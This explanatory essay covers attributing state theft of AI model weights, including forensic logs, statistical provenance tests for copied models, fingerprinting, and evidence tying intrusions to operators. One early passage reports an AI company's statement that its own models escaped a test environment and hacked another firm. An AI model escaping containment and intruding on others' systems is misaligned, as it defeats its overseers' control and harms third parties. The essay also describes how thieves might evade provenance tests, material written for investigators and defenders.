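# Attributing State Cyber Theft Before Retaliating, and the Proof a Stolen AI Model Would Require

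## What attribution means and why a response waits on it

Attribution is the judgement of who is responsible for a cyber operation, such as an intrusion into someone else's computers to spy, steal or do damage. People use the word for the investigation, its conclusion and the announcement that sometimes follows, which causes much confusion. Police, diplomats and soldiers all depend on the result. The security scholars Rid and Buchanan observed in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014) that almost any response to an offence requires identifying the offender first.

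Take a company that trains large AI models and discovers that someone has copied the weights of its best one, the learned numbers that make up the model. The logs show a very large transfer to a rented server abroad. Officials suspect a foreign state that has wanted this technology for years. Within a day they have a suspect and a motive, and almost nothing that would justify acting on either. "Who did it?" runs together at least five questions:

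1. Did anyone take anything? Copying leaves the original in place, and an odd transfer can have an innocent cause.
2. Which machines carried the operation?
3. Who was the operator, the person or group that carried out the intrusion?
4. Which organisation employed or hired that operator?
5. Which government, if any, was the sponsor? A sponsor is a government body that ordered, paid for, directed or knowingly tolerated the operation.

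The answers can point to different people and countries. Herbert Lin gives a hypothetical example in his Hoover Institution essay *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. Someone attacks a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84, but George has taken control of it from a keyboard in Greece. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's Federal Security Service. Two weeks earlier, Ivan told Sergey over dinner that a facility in San Francisco was giving him trouble, but neither man mentioned hacking.

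An investigator who stops at the nearest machine blames Karen. George's passport suggests China, but his employer is a gang, and Russia's responsibility depends on what a remark at dinner amounted to, which examining a hard disk can't settle. Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible, and he argues that which one an official needs depends on the decision at hand. Blocking an attack in progress may take only a machine's address, while a prosecutor has to identify a person, and sanctioning a government requires tracing the attack from the machine to the person and from the person to that government.

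The culprit may not be a state, or even a person. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports OpenAI's July 2026 statement that its own AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. An investigator who considered only hostile governments would have missed that explanation.

### Technical, public and legal attribution

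Governments also use "attribution" for three different acts, which *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes. Technical attribution links an intrusion to particular machines, tools and operators using forensic evidence. Public attribution, which the paper calls political, is a government's open statement that a named actor or state was responsible. Legal attribution is the finding that conduct counts as an act of a state under international law. Two Chinese and two European lawyers wrote the paper, so these distinctions do not reflect only the views of the governments that make most of the accusations.

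A state can have one of these without the others. The usual example of a government staying silent is the theft of tens of millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which became public in 2015. Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues (2017), in *Stateless Attribution*, noted that many people held the Chinese government responsible, yet two years later the US government had still not publicly accused it. According to the think tank ORF America, malicious incidents are ubiquitous but public attributions are rare. A government that knows who stole from it still has to decide whether a public accusation serves its interests.

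A government can suggest who was responsible without accusing them. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defence secretary, described Shamoon, a virus that had disabled 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco. A few paragraphs later he spoke of Iran's efforts in cyberspace. The press reported that he had blamed Iran, though Rid and Buchanan point out that he had disclosed no link between Iran and the virus. Security companies also publish attributions, often in more detail than governments do, but a company's report does not commit any state to anything.

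The gap between public and legal attribution matters most for retaliation. A minister may name a foreign state on the strength of intelligence and political judgement, but that statement cannot by itself justify a countermeasure. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state may take to make another state stop a breach of international law or make reparation for it. Chen and colleagues explain that it requires an earlier wrongful act that the law of state responsibility attributes to the target. Tsagourias and Farrell (2020), in *Cyber attribution*, find that technical and legal investigators use different methods and tests, and that "responsibility gaps" result. Even with good forensics, investigators may know exactly who broke in and still be unable to hold a state legally responsible.

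### Attribution as a process

Rid and Buchanan described attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty on three levels. For years, much of the writing on cyber security had treated it as a problem that could either be solved or not. Many writers blamed the design of the internet and concluded that only a redesign could fully fix the problem. They also tended to assume that the evidence, once found, would need no interpretation. Rid and Buchanan considered these views limited, but not wrong.

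At the tactical level, investigators ask how the intrusion worked. For stolen weights, that means finding how the intruder got in, which account read the files and how the data left. At the operational level, analysts build and test competing explanations of what kind of operation it was, including how much preparation it took, whether the same servers or methods appear in other break-ins and whether an insider helped. The strategic level covers who was responsible and why, how much damage they did and what response would be appropriate. The work does not have to start at the tactical level. An intercepted message may alert a government to a theft before the company detects it, and a new forensic detail can overturn a theory that senior officials had already accepted.

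Attribution usually becomes less certain as investigators move from how an intrusion happened to who was responsible and why. Forensic traces can show how an intruder entered a network, but "exploit code rarely reveals motivation", as Rid and Buchanan put it, so investigators need other sources. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions discovered in 1998, in which foreign spies copied material from the US Defense and Energy Departments, NASA, military contractors and universities. The case at first overwhelmed the FBI. In 1999 defence intelligence staff began adding intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment there. Only then could they attribute the operation to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

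Rid and Buchanan think that only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with a high level of certainty. Davis and colleagues are more hopeful about private investigators and cite many inquiries that succeeded without secret intelligence, but they concede that some cases can't be solved without it. The theft of a leading AI model by a capable intelligence service would probably be one of those cases. Neither the laboratory nor the government could attribute the theft alone, because the laboratory would have the logs and the government would have the intercepts and reports from its agents.

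The record since then supports the process view more than the old pessimism. Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that a lot of significant cyber activity has been attributed, contrary to conventional wisdom. But the published successes are a skewed sample, because operations in which nobody slips up are less likely to produce a report. Rid and Buchanan took most of their examples from company reports, and they acknowledge that the most convincing evidence generally came from an operator's mistake or carelessness. They also warn that the quality of attribution depends on skill, time and how careful the adversary is. A first-rate service would be careful, and attributing a theft to it would take more skill and time.

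Prejudice can do as much harm to attribution as missing evidence. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few local Shia activists were behind Shamoon, and who then assume that Iran must have directed them. The evidence would identify only the activists, and the investigators would be relying on their own expectations to blame Iran. Officials investigating a theft from an AI laboratory could make the same mistake. Learning that an employee with a Chinese passport copied the weights would give them a lead, but it would not show that Beijing had asked for anything.

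### Stolen weights and the public record

Weights are attractive to thieves because whoever has them can use the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. No company can then monitor the copy or restrict its use. The defender's one advantage is that the files run to terabytes, which makes a bulk transfer easier to spot. In distillation, by contrast, a developer questions an existing model and trains a new one on its outputs, without access to the weights. The result is an imitation, and its maker may have used only ordinary customer accounts, in breach of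 the terms of service.

Few thefts of weights are publicly known, and the leaks RAND cited in 2024 are not precedents for blaming a government. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It was referring to a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

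On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights, and for an account of their defences. Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report, contrasted the many cases of distillation that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported with the handful of known weight thefts. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately answered Reuters' request for comment.

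Senators had put similar questions to nine companies in April, with answers due by 20 May. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked how many Chinese nationals had privileged access to weights and how the firms watched for insider threats. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) adds that the letter asked whether the firms could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they had policies to notify the government of security threats. The last question suggests that the senators did not assume firms would report such threats. A laboratory may miss a theft or keep quiet about one, so a short list of known thefts is weak evidence that few have happened.

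Later disclosures concern other kinds of taking. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report which found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Some of the report's evidence is in a classified annex. Criminals also steal access to models. In Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026), researchers at Google and Mandiant describe an attacker who used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours. The victim was billed nearly a million dollars, but the attacker did not need to copy the model. "Stolen AI" can thus mean copied weights, a distilled imitation or fraudulent use of an account, and a government has to know which before it looks for a culprit.

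### The price of error and of delay

A wrong accusation harms the accuser as well as the accused. It damages the government's credibility for its next claim, leaves the real thief free to continue, and can start a quarrel with a state that did nothing. *Bumpy road to a meaningful international law of cyber attribution* (2019) argues that fear of escalation makes confident attribution more important. A countermeasure against the wrong state would itself be unlawful, because there would be no prior breach to excuse it. Even an accurate accusation may provoke retaliation. Shepard and Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, reported in July 2026 that Beijing, which denies having used distillation unfairly, had promised reprisals for any American penalties on Chinese AI companies over the practice.

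Failing to name the attacker, or naming it too late, also carries risks. Lin writes that a victim who cannot establish responsibility may struggle to stop the harm, cannot punish anyone and will find it hard to deter the next attempt. Rid and Buchanan warn that states may lose their fear of exposure if intrusions repeatedly bring no consequences. Davis and colleagues call persuasive attribution a prerequisite for publicly holding anyone accountable, but add that it may achieve little against attackers who do not care about being exposed.

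When a model's weights are stolen, the technical investigation cannot wait, because the intruder may still be inside the network or attacking another laboratory. Publicly naming a government can usually wait longer, since an announcement will not recover the stolen copy. The extra weeks may allow investigators to turn a suspicion into a case that allies will accept.

Investigators start by showing that the model was taken. They then trace the intrusion to the people who ran it, look for a link between those people and a government, and state how sure they are. Officials compare these findings with the proof each possible response requires. They decide whether to accuse anyone in public, how much evidence to release, and whether to wait for allies before acting. New evidence can send investigators or officials back to an earlier step.

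## Showing that a model was taken

Before a laboratory asks who stole its model, it must show that someone accessed the weights, that someone copied them and that the copy left the laboratory's systems. The relevant records differ for each point, and the last point is usually the hardest to prove.

Access logs list which account opened the weight files, from which machine and when. An entry proves little by itself, because servers routinely load the weights to run the model. Investigators therefore look for a read that matches no scheduled job, or one by an account whose owner was on holiday. If the laboratory encrypts the files, they also check who used the decryption key, because a thief can't use the encrypted files without it.

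Signs of copying often appear on a second machine inside the network, where the intruder gathered the files and packed them for sending. Investigators search that machine for a large new archive or traces of a deleted one.

Investigators need records of outbound traffic to show that the weights left the network. These records typically give the source, destination, time and volume of each connection, but not its contents. Three terabytes sent to an unfamiliar server could be the weights or a misconfigured backup. The case is much stronger if one machine read the weights at 02:10, began sending at 02:20 and sent about as many bytes as the packed files contain. An employee who carries the weights out on a disk creates no outbound traffic, so investigators would check records of attached devices and of who entered the building.

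Three terabytes is 3 × 10¹² bytes, or 2.4 × 10¹³ bits. Transferring that much at a steady one gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second takes 24,000 seconds, or 6 hours 40 minutes. A thief who first reduces each of the model's numbers from 16 bits to 4 has a quarter as much to send, but the model loses some quality.

| Steady rate | 3 terabytes | 0.75 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
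| 1 gigabit per second | 6 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 2 days 19 hours | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 28 days | 7 days |

A fast transfer is easy to notice but may finish before anyone reacts, while a slow one is easier to miss. A laboratory that deletes its traffic records after two weeks would never have a complete record of a 28-day transfer.

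Missing logs limit what the laboratory can claim. If the access log survives but nobody recorded traffic leaving the part of the network where the weights were stored, the laboratory can say that an unauthorised account read the complete weights, but not that they left the building. Its engineers should still assume the weights were stolen and replace every key, but a minister who announced a theft would be going beyond the evidence. A gap in the logs is suspicious because intruders with administrator rights can delete them, but a misconfigured server can leave the same gap. AI tools may search the surviving records faster, but they can't recover records that nobody kept.

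### When a suspect model appears

More evidence may turn up months later, if somebody releases a model that looks like the missing one. A provenance test is a statistical test of whether one model derives from another. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) lists changes a thief might have made to the weights by then: fine-tuning them (training them further on new material), pruning parts away, storing the numbers less precisely or rearranging them. These changes can hide the model's origin while keeping most of its abilities. A good test must still recognise the altered copy without matching an unrelated model that shares its architecture.

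The tester takes the innocent explanation as the null hypothesis and calculates a test statistic, a number that measures the resemblance. The p-value is the probability of a resemblance at least that strong if the innocent explanation were true.

### Comparing the weights

If the tester has both sets of weights, the best-documented method comes from Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small calculating elements that each have their own row of weights. The order of the units has no meaning, so two separately trained models have no reason to hold similar units in the same positions. Fine-tuning changes the rows but leaves them where they were. The test looks for this shared order:

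1. Take the same layer from both models, with one row of weights for each hidden unit.
2. Pair every row in the first model with a row in the second, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the positions of the paired units, r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the gap between the positions in a pair.
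4. Convert r into a p-value and combine the p-values from all the layers.

r is 1 if every unit is still in its place and close to 0 if the models are unrelated. In a layer of 10,000 units, chance moves r by about 0.01 either way, so an r of 0.05 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 public models with the same architecture, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs produced extremely small p-values, including pairs in which one model had received further training equal to 37.5% of its parent's original training budget. The tester sets the false alarm rate by choosing a threshold. At 1%, the test will wrongly flag about one unrelated pair in a hundred as related. Zhu and colleagues also confirmed that Miqu-70B, the model behind the Mistral leak of January 2024, derived from Meta's Llama 2.

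A thief can defeat this version by shuffling the model's hidden units, which doesn't change its answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test. Many models have layers with two linked matrices, and any shuffle must reorder the rows of both in the same way. The test matches one model's units to the other's twice, once using each matrix, and checks whether the two matchings agree. It has no mathematical guarantee, but its results on 141 unrelated pairs were spread out much as true p-values would be, and its results on related pairs stayed near zero. Retraining any one of a model's 32 such layers from scratch did not hide the model's origin.

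They also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, to check whether similarity alone would produce a false match. It did not, though one of the four p-values from the second test was 0.027. A government using the conventional 5% threshold would have called that a match and accused an innocent developer. Governments should instead require the extremely small p-values that real copies produce.

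The null hypothesis matters for a theft case because a distilled model counts as independent under it. Someone who only trained on another model's answers started from different random weights, so a match here indicates that the weights themselves were reused. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a model's initial fingerprint survived training, and that two models' fingerprints did not converge even when the models were trained on identical data in identical order.

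Some rival methods feed text through both models and compare what happens inside, so a dishonest accuser could rig the result by choosing the text. *SELF* (2025) describes how an attacker could choose inputs that made Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B look like a relative of Meta's Llama2-7B, although the two are unrelated. Methods that read only the weights, such as the one in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), avoid this weakness because they take no inputs. With any of these methods, outsiders can't check the result if the laboratory keeps its own weights secret, so sceptics would have to trust whoever ran the comparison.

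### Comparing the answers

A company that stole a model would be unwise to publish the weights. It might sell access instead, leaving investigators able only to send prompts and study the replies. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models. The test statistic is the share of prompts on which the suspect and the parent produce the same next token. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the parent no more often than with that control. The tester declares a match only after rejecting every null hypothesis, with an overall error limit of 5%.

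Suppose the suspect agrees with the parent on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts (40%) and with the closest control on 1,050 (35%). The standard error of the difference is about 1.25 percentage points, so the gap is four standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance.

In trials on more than 600 public models, Nikolić and colleagues found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of the matches they declared were correct. Up to one match in ten was therefore wrong, despite the 5% limit, because that limit covers only luck in the choice of prompts and not the chance that two developers trained on similar data and got similar models. Using more prompts made this problem worse, because the test picked up fainter resemblances. Poor controls caused far more errors. With only four randomly chosen controls in the more varied of their two collections, fewer than 10% of the declared matches were correct.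 When investigators already had one parent in mind, as they probably would after a theft, nearly all the matches were correct. But the largest models in these trials had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial model.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the order in which the victim's model was trained on its examples, which only the victim is likely to have. A model retains recent examples slightly better than early ones. The tester measures the probability the suspect model assigns to each example and correlates it with the example's place in the sequence. If the suspect is independent of the victim's training run (the null hypothesis), a properly shuffled sequence should show no correlation. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was around one in a hundred million or lower.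 The method needs the suspect's token probabilities, or enough queries to estimate them.

Output tests are weaker proof of theft than weight tests, because a distilled model also resembles the original and isn't independent of the original's training run. A laboratory with only output tests would still have to rule out distillation by searching its customer accounts.

*SetPrint* (2026), one of the newer methods, compares how two models' answers change when the tester alters the questions slightly, and it outperformed comparable methods on a standard benchmark. But the newer methods have not dealt with a thief who interferes with the test. *Stemma* (2026) assumes that the suspect's provider does not detect, filter or alter the answers to test questions, and Nikolić and colleagues made a similar assumption. A company backed by an intelligence service might well screen incoming questions, so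 a negative result would not clear it.

### Planted fingerprints

A laboratory can also prepare for theft by training its model to give secret answers to secret questions. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes two earlier schemes. One uses eight queries and a single key, all random strings. The other uses 1,024 pairs of ordinary questions and slightly wrong answers, such as "Deutsch" for Germany's official language. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model never learned the secret answers, and the statistic is how often they appear. In the paper's trials, the owner runs the detection five times and averages the results, and anything below five out of five counts as unreliable.

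A correct random string in reply to a secret question is evidence a minister can understand. A distilled imitation would probably not learn the string, since nobody distilling the model would have reason to ask the question. But the laboratory must plant the secret before the theft, and Kuditipudi and colleagues consider this a drawback because it means altering the model. Once the laboratory reveals a question to prove its case, the thief can also block that question.

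### The Pangu and Qwen dispute

On 4 July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused the Chinese company Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen-2.5 14B, a model by another Chinese company, Alibaba. Huawei had said that it trained Pangu from scratch. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), alleged that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had expanded the finished model into one with many specialised sub-networks and trained it further.

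Their statistic is simply the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers in a matrix vary. They calculated it for four matrices in every layer, plotted the results from the first layer to the last, and correlated Pangu's curves with Qwen's. The four correlations ran from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, while most other pairs among the twelve models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Known relatives, including one upcycled model, also had similar curves.

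Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge the next day. Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab's statement that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The accusers had also found an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's code. *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (zhangxinyuezhangxinyue, 2025) reports Huawei's answer that it followed open-source licences and marked borrowed code as they require. That is a fair but limited reply, since a company can reuse published code and still train its own weights. Alibaba had not commented.

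Some commentators on Chinese forums reasonably objected that standard deviations alone cannot establish that one model came from another. The method reduces a matrix of millions of numbers to a single number, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so two smooth curves can correlate strongly by chance. Yoon and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attributed to natural variation between related models, and 0.927 is not far above that. They did not measure how often unrelated models reach such a figure, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

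The accusers gave readers reasons to distrust them. The paper gives two different figures for Pangu's claimed training, 13 trillion tokens and 15 trillion. The original posting disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, though The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that an archived copy survived. *LLM-Fingerprint*, a re-upload by the user sweetsky123, adds more similarities between the two models but says that one or two overlaps could be coincidence. It also cites messages from supposed Huawei whistleblowers whose identities nobody could confirm.

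The correlation justified further investigation but was too weak to settle whether one model was copied from the other. Since both sets of weights were public, other researchers could have compared the models unit by unit, as Zhu and colleagues do. Even proof of copying would not have shown a break-in, because Alibaba had published Qwen for anyone to download. The offence would have been a false claim of originality, and perhaps a breach of the licence.

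### Limits of a match

A match between a stolen model and a foreign one shows that the two are related, but not who took the weights or how. The company running the copy may have stolen it, bought it from a criminal or downloaded it after someone else leaked it. The test on Miqu, for example, established which model it came from but not who leaked it. A match would not prove that a government ordered or knew of the theft. Two models can also match because both descend from a third, so the laboratory has to document that it trained its own from scratch.

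Investigators can't test a stolen model if the thief never gives outsiders access to it. An intelligence service, for example, could run the copy on its own computers to write malicious code or sort intercepted messages. The case would then depend on the original logs and whatever the accusing government's spies can learn.

### Getting the evidence to the government

The laboratory holds the access logs, the key records, the training history and the original weights. If it rents its computers, the cloud provider may hold many of the traffic records. The firm that rented out the receiving server holds the records from the other end of the connection. In the United States, the laboratory would normally call the FBI, which can ask a court to order an American provider to hand over its records. If the server is in another country, getting its records requires help from that country's authorities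 or an intelligence operation.

The laboratory should first stop automatic deletion and copy the logs before they expire. It should calculate a cryptographic hash of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and record everyone who handles the copy. An ally or a court can then check months later that the evidence is the same. The covering report should separate what the records contain from what the staff infer. If the records show that one account read all the files and the same machine then sent 3 terabytes to a particular address, the report should present that as an observation and label any claim that China stole the model as a theory.

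A company may not want to share evidence of a theft because its logs can expose customers' data and the company's own security failures, and because news of the theft may frighten investors.

Officials have reason to be cautious too, because the laboratory is the victim and may be a commercial rival of the company it accuses. They should have an independent team repeat any provenance test on the laboratory's premises, so that the weights don't leave the laboratory again. The team should fix the method, inputs and threshold before it sees a result, since *SELF* found that a tester who is free to choose the inputs can produce a match between unrelated models.

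## Tracing an intrusion to the people who ran it

Once a laboratory has shown that someone took its model's weights, investigators usually have a few network addresses, some account names and perhaps files the intruder left behind. They try to identify the intruder by comparing these traces with those from earlier break-ins.

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, lists five kinds of evidence for attributing an intrusion in *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018): tradecraft, infrastructure, malware, intent, and indicators from external sources such as security companies and the press. The guide puts tradecraft first because habits are harder to change than tools. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, a guide for practitioners, sorts much the same evidence into six categories: victim, targeting intent, tradecraft, tooling,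 identity artifacts, and infrastructure.

### The kinds of evidence

Infrastructure means the servers, domain names and network addresses that carried the operation. It can link two intrusions if both used the same server. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) reports that Sandworm, a group within Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, reused addresses and domain names across several attacks, including one on Ukraine's power grid in 2015. The location of a server proves much less, because anyone can rent one abroad for a few dollars or take over someone else's machine, like Karen's in Lin's example. According to American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution*, the SolarWinds espionage campaign ran for nine months before the security company FireEye reported it in 2020. In that time, a hosting company can rent one address to several unrelated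 customers. Network addresses, domain names and file hashes are indicators of compromise, or traces of an intrusion. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (2025) describes them as short-lived because operators can easily change them.

Programmers reuse their own code, so new malware may contain parts of an older program. Adamov and Carlsson cite Agent.BTZ, which an attacker used against the US Defense Department in 2008 and which shares a significant amount of code with Snake, the later malware of a Russian group called Turla. Such overlap is strong evidence only while the code stays private, because others can copy parts of a sample once it is public. Many groups also use the same ready-made tools, such as Cobalt Strike and Mimikatz. A thief who logs in to a laboratory with an employee's password may not need malware.

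Tradecraft is an operator's habitual methods, such as how it breaks in, which commands it types and how it packs stolen files. APT28, another GRU group, habitually sends deceptive emails to collect passwords. In April 2016 it used a password stolen this way to enter the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee's network. Faking tradecraft takes more work than renting a server, because an impostor has to keep up someone else's habits for weeks. But according to the official guide, a habit is weaker evidence once it becomes public, because others can imitate it.

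Working hours and language can suggest where the operators live. Mandiant, an American security company, used such clues in its 2013 report on a group it called APT1. Over two years it recorded the operators logging in to their attack servers 1,905 times, 97% of them with the keyboard set to simplified Chinese. Three years later a supposed Romanian hacker called Guccifer 2.0 published documents stolen from the Democrats, and researchers found Russian language settings and time-zone clues in the files. Anyone can change a language setting in seconds, but keeping another country's office hours for years is much harder because the staff may have to work at night. Even a genuine schedule only narrows the search, since Beijing shares its time zone with Singapore and Manila. An intrusion run by an AI agent may not follow office hours at all.

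The choice of target suggests who had a motive. Many people believe that the United States and Israel made Stuxnet, the malware discovered in 2010 that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, partly because both wanted to stop that programme. An impostor can create this clue with no extra work by attacking a victim that already has an obvious enemy. The culprit may also be one of the victim's partners. Curated Intelligence's *Threat Group Naming Schemes In Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2022) discusses a report by the company Check Point on a Chinese group that was apparently spying on Russia's state-owned defence institutes, although the two governments are partners. For stolen AI weights, motive is especially weak evidence because nearly every large state and every rival developer has one.

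Operators' mistakes can lead to a named person, which other forensic clues rarely do. Slides from *Enhanced Attribution*, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, show how analysts might connect an operator's nicknames, outside jobs and personal accounts to the servers used in an attack. One slide lists an operator's hobbies as photography, malware and cycling, though DARPA has blacked out his name and address. A single clue may have been planted to mislead analysts, but it would be hard to invent years of payments and photographs to support it.

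Investigators can still pick the wrong person. In January 2022 an operation called WhisperGate attacked Ukrainian government systems. American prosecutors later charged five members of the GRU's Unit 29155 and Amin Stigal, a 22-year-old Russian civilian, over the attack. In 2025 the news site The Insider obtained logs from a server that the unit had left unprotected. According to Adamov and Carlsson, The Insider reported that Stigal's father, Timur, had actually carried out the unit's campaigns.

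Informants and intercepted communications can show what the operators were doing at the time. In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence officers had broken into the network of the Russian group Cozy Bear in 2014 and taken over a security camera that showed who entered the group's office. To deceive a service with that access, hackers would have to stage a false operation inside their own building. An informant's account is easier to falsify, because he may lie for money or repeat what his employers want the other side to hear.

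### How distinctive known groups are

The official guide ranks tradecraft first, so it matters whether groups' recorded habits differ. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2026) tested this in *Kitten or Panda?* using two public catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK and Malpedia, which list the techniques, malware and tools that analysts have seen known groups use. For each group, the researchers looked for at least one behaviour that the catalogue records for no other group.

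Only 34% of the groups in ATT&CK used a technique that no other group used. Software looked much more distinctive in ATT&CK, where 73% of groups used at least one program that no other group did, but the figure was only 24% in the broader Malpedia catalogue. When Saha and colleagues merged the two catalogues, fewer than 30% of groups had any unique behaviour. Even after they added the software flaws that each group had exploited and further techniques from published reports, 64% of groups still had nothing unique.

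An investigator who finds a familiar technique in a laboratory's network therefore often can't tell which of several groups used it. Even a behaviour that looks unique may just not have been recorded elsewhere yet, and the lower software figure in the broader catalogue suggests that this happens often. But the test is strict, and a group with no unique habit may still be recognisable by an unusual combination of common ones.

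Adamov and Carlsson tried to identify the group behind WhisperGate from such a combination. They trained eight standard classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, on the indicators and techniques of ten groups, then gave them the evidence from WhisperGate. The correct answer was Ember Bear, which is what the security company CrowdStrike calls the hackers of Unit 29155. Five of the eight classified the attack as the work of Sandworm, which belongs to a different GRU unit. A neural network gave Sandworm a 92% probability, while a method called naive Bayes gave Ember Bear 92% on the same evidence. ChatGPT also ranked Sandworm highest at first, and its likelihoods for the five leading suspects added up to 330%. Adamov and Carlsson report that ChatGPT did better after fine-tuning or when given additional intelligence.

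Both units belong to the GRU, so the confusion would matter to a prosecutor charging individual officers but not to a government considering sanctions on the whole service.

### Adding up the clues

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a clue favours one suspect over the alternatives. It is the probability of finding the clue if the suspect carried out the intrusion, divided by the probability of finding it if someone else did. Suppose a piece of code appears in half of one group's intrusions and in a tenth of everyone else's. Its likelihood ratio for that group is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

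To update a suspicion, the investigator multiplies the odds by the ratio. Even odds are 1 to 1, so the code raises them to 5 to 1, a probability of 5/6, or about 83%. If the intruder also used a server linked to the group, and that clue has a ratio of 4, the odds become 20 to 1, a probability of 20/21, or about 95%.

The second multiplication is valid only if the clues are independent, meaning that finding one doesn't make the other more likely, whoever the culprit was. Code and servers often aren't independent. If the malware came with the server's address already written into it, anyone who copied the malware would also have contacted the server. The server's ratio given the code is then 1, so the answer stays at 83%.

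| Starting odds | Ratio for the code | Ratio for the server, given the code | Final odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5 | 4 (independent) | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 to 1 | 5 | 2 (partly repeats the code) | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 to 1 | 5 | 1 (only repeats the code) | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 (independent) | 20 to 7 | 74% |
| 1 to 7 | 5 | 1 (only repeats the code) | 5 to 7 | 42% |

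The last two rows start with eight equally likely groups instead of an even chance. The same two clues that seemed conclusive now leave about one chance in four that the suspect is innocent. If the server adds no evidence beyond the code, the suspect is probably innocent. Nobody knows the ratios this exactly, but the arithmetic is still useful because analysts who do it must say what else could explain a clue and whether they have counted it twice.

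More clues do not help much if they fit every suspect. *ARCANE* (Weinberg, 2026) simulated eight state-backed groups, each running twelve campaigns over 18 months. The simulated defenders planted beacons, hidden trackers that report back when a thief opens the files containing them. The program used these reports to profile each campaign on 24 features, such as time zone, tools and use of the anonymity network Tor. It then compared each new campaign with the earlier ones and updated the odds that each group was responsible.

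The program named the right group 30.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. A simpler method that compared each campaign with an average profile of each group scored 43.2%, although the difference from the program's score was not statistically significant. The program's average confidence in its first choice was 0.137, and a month-by-month chart shows it at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, far below the 0.85 that Weinberg required for a high-confidence attribution. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two campaigns was 0.848 when the same group ran both, but it was still 0.802 when different groups ran them. Giving the program more past campaigns did not make it more accurate.

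Weinberg attributes the low confidence to the groups' shared security habits, which make careful operators look alike. He may be right, but his formula also helps keep confidence low. If a campaign matched one group perfectly and the other seven not at all, a single update would raise that group's probability from 12.5% to only about 21%. The similarity scores are therefore better evidence for his explanation than the confidence figures are. He also found that accuracy barely changed when the simulated groups tried harder to hide. He concludes that evasion isn't the main obstacle, but accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

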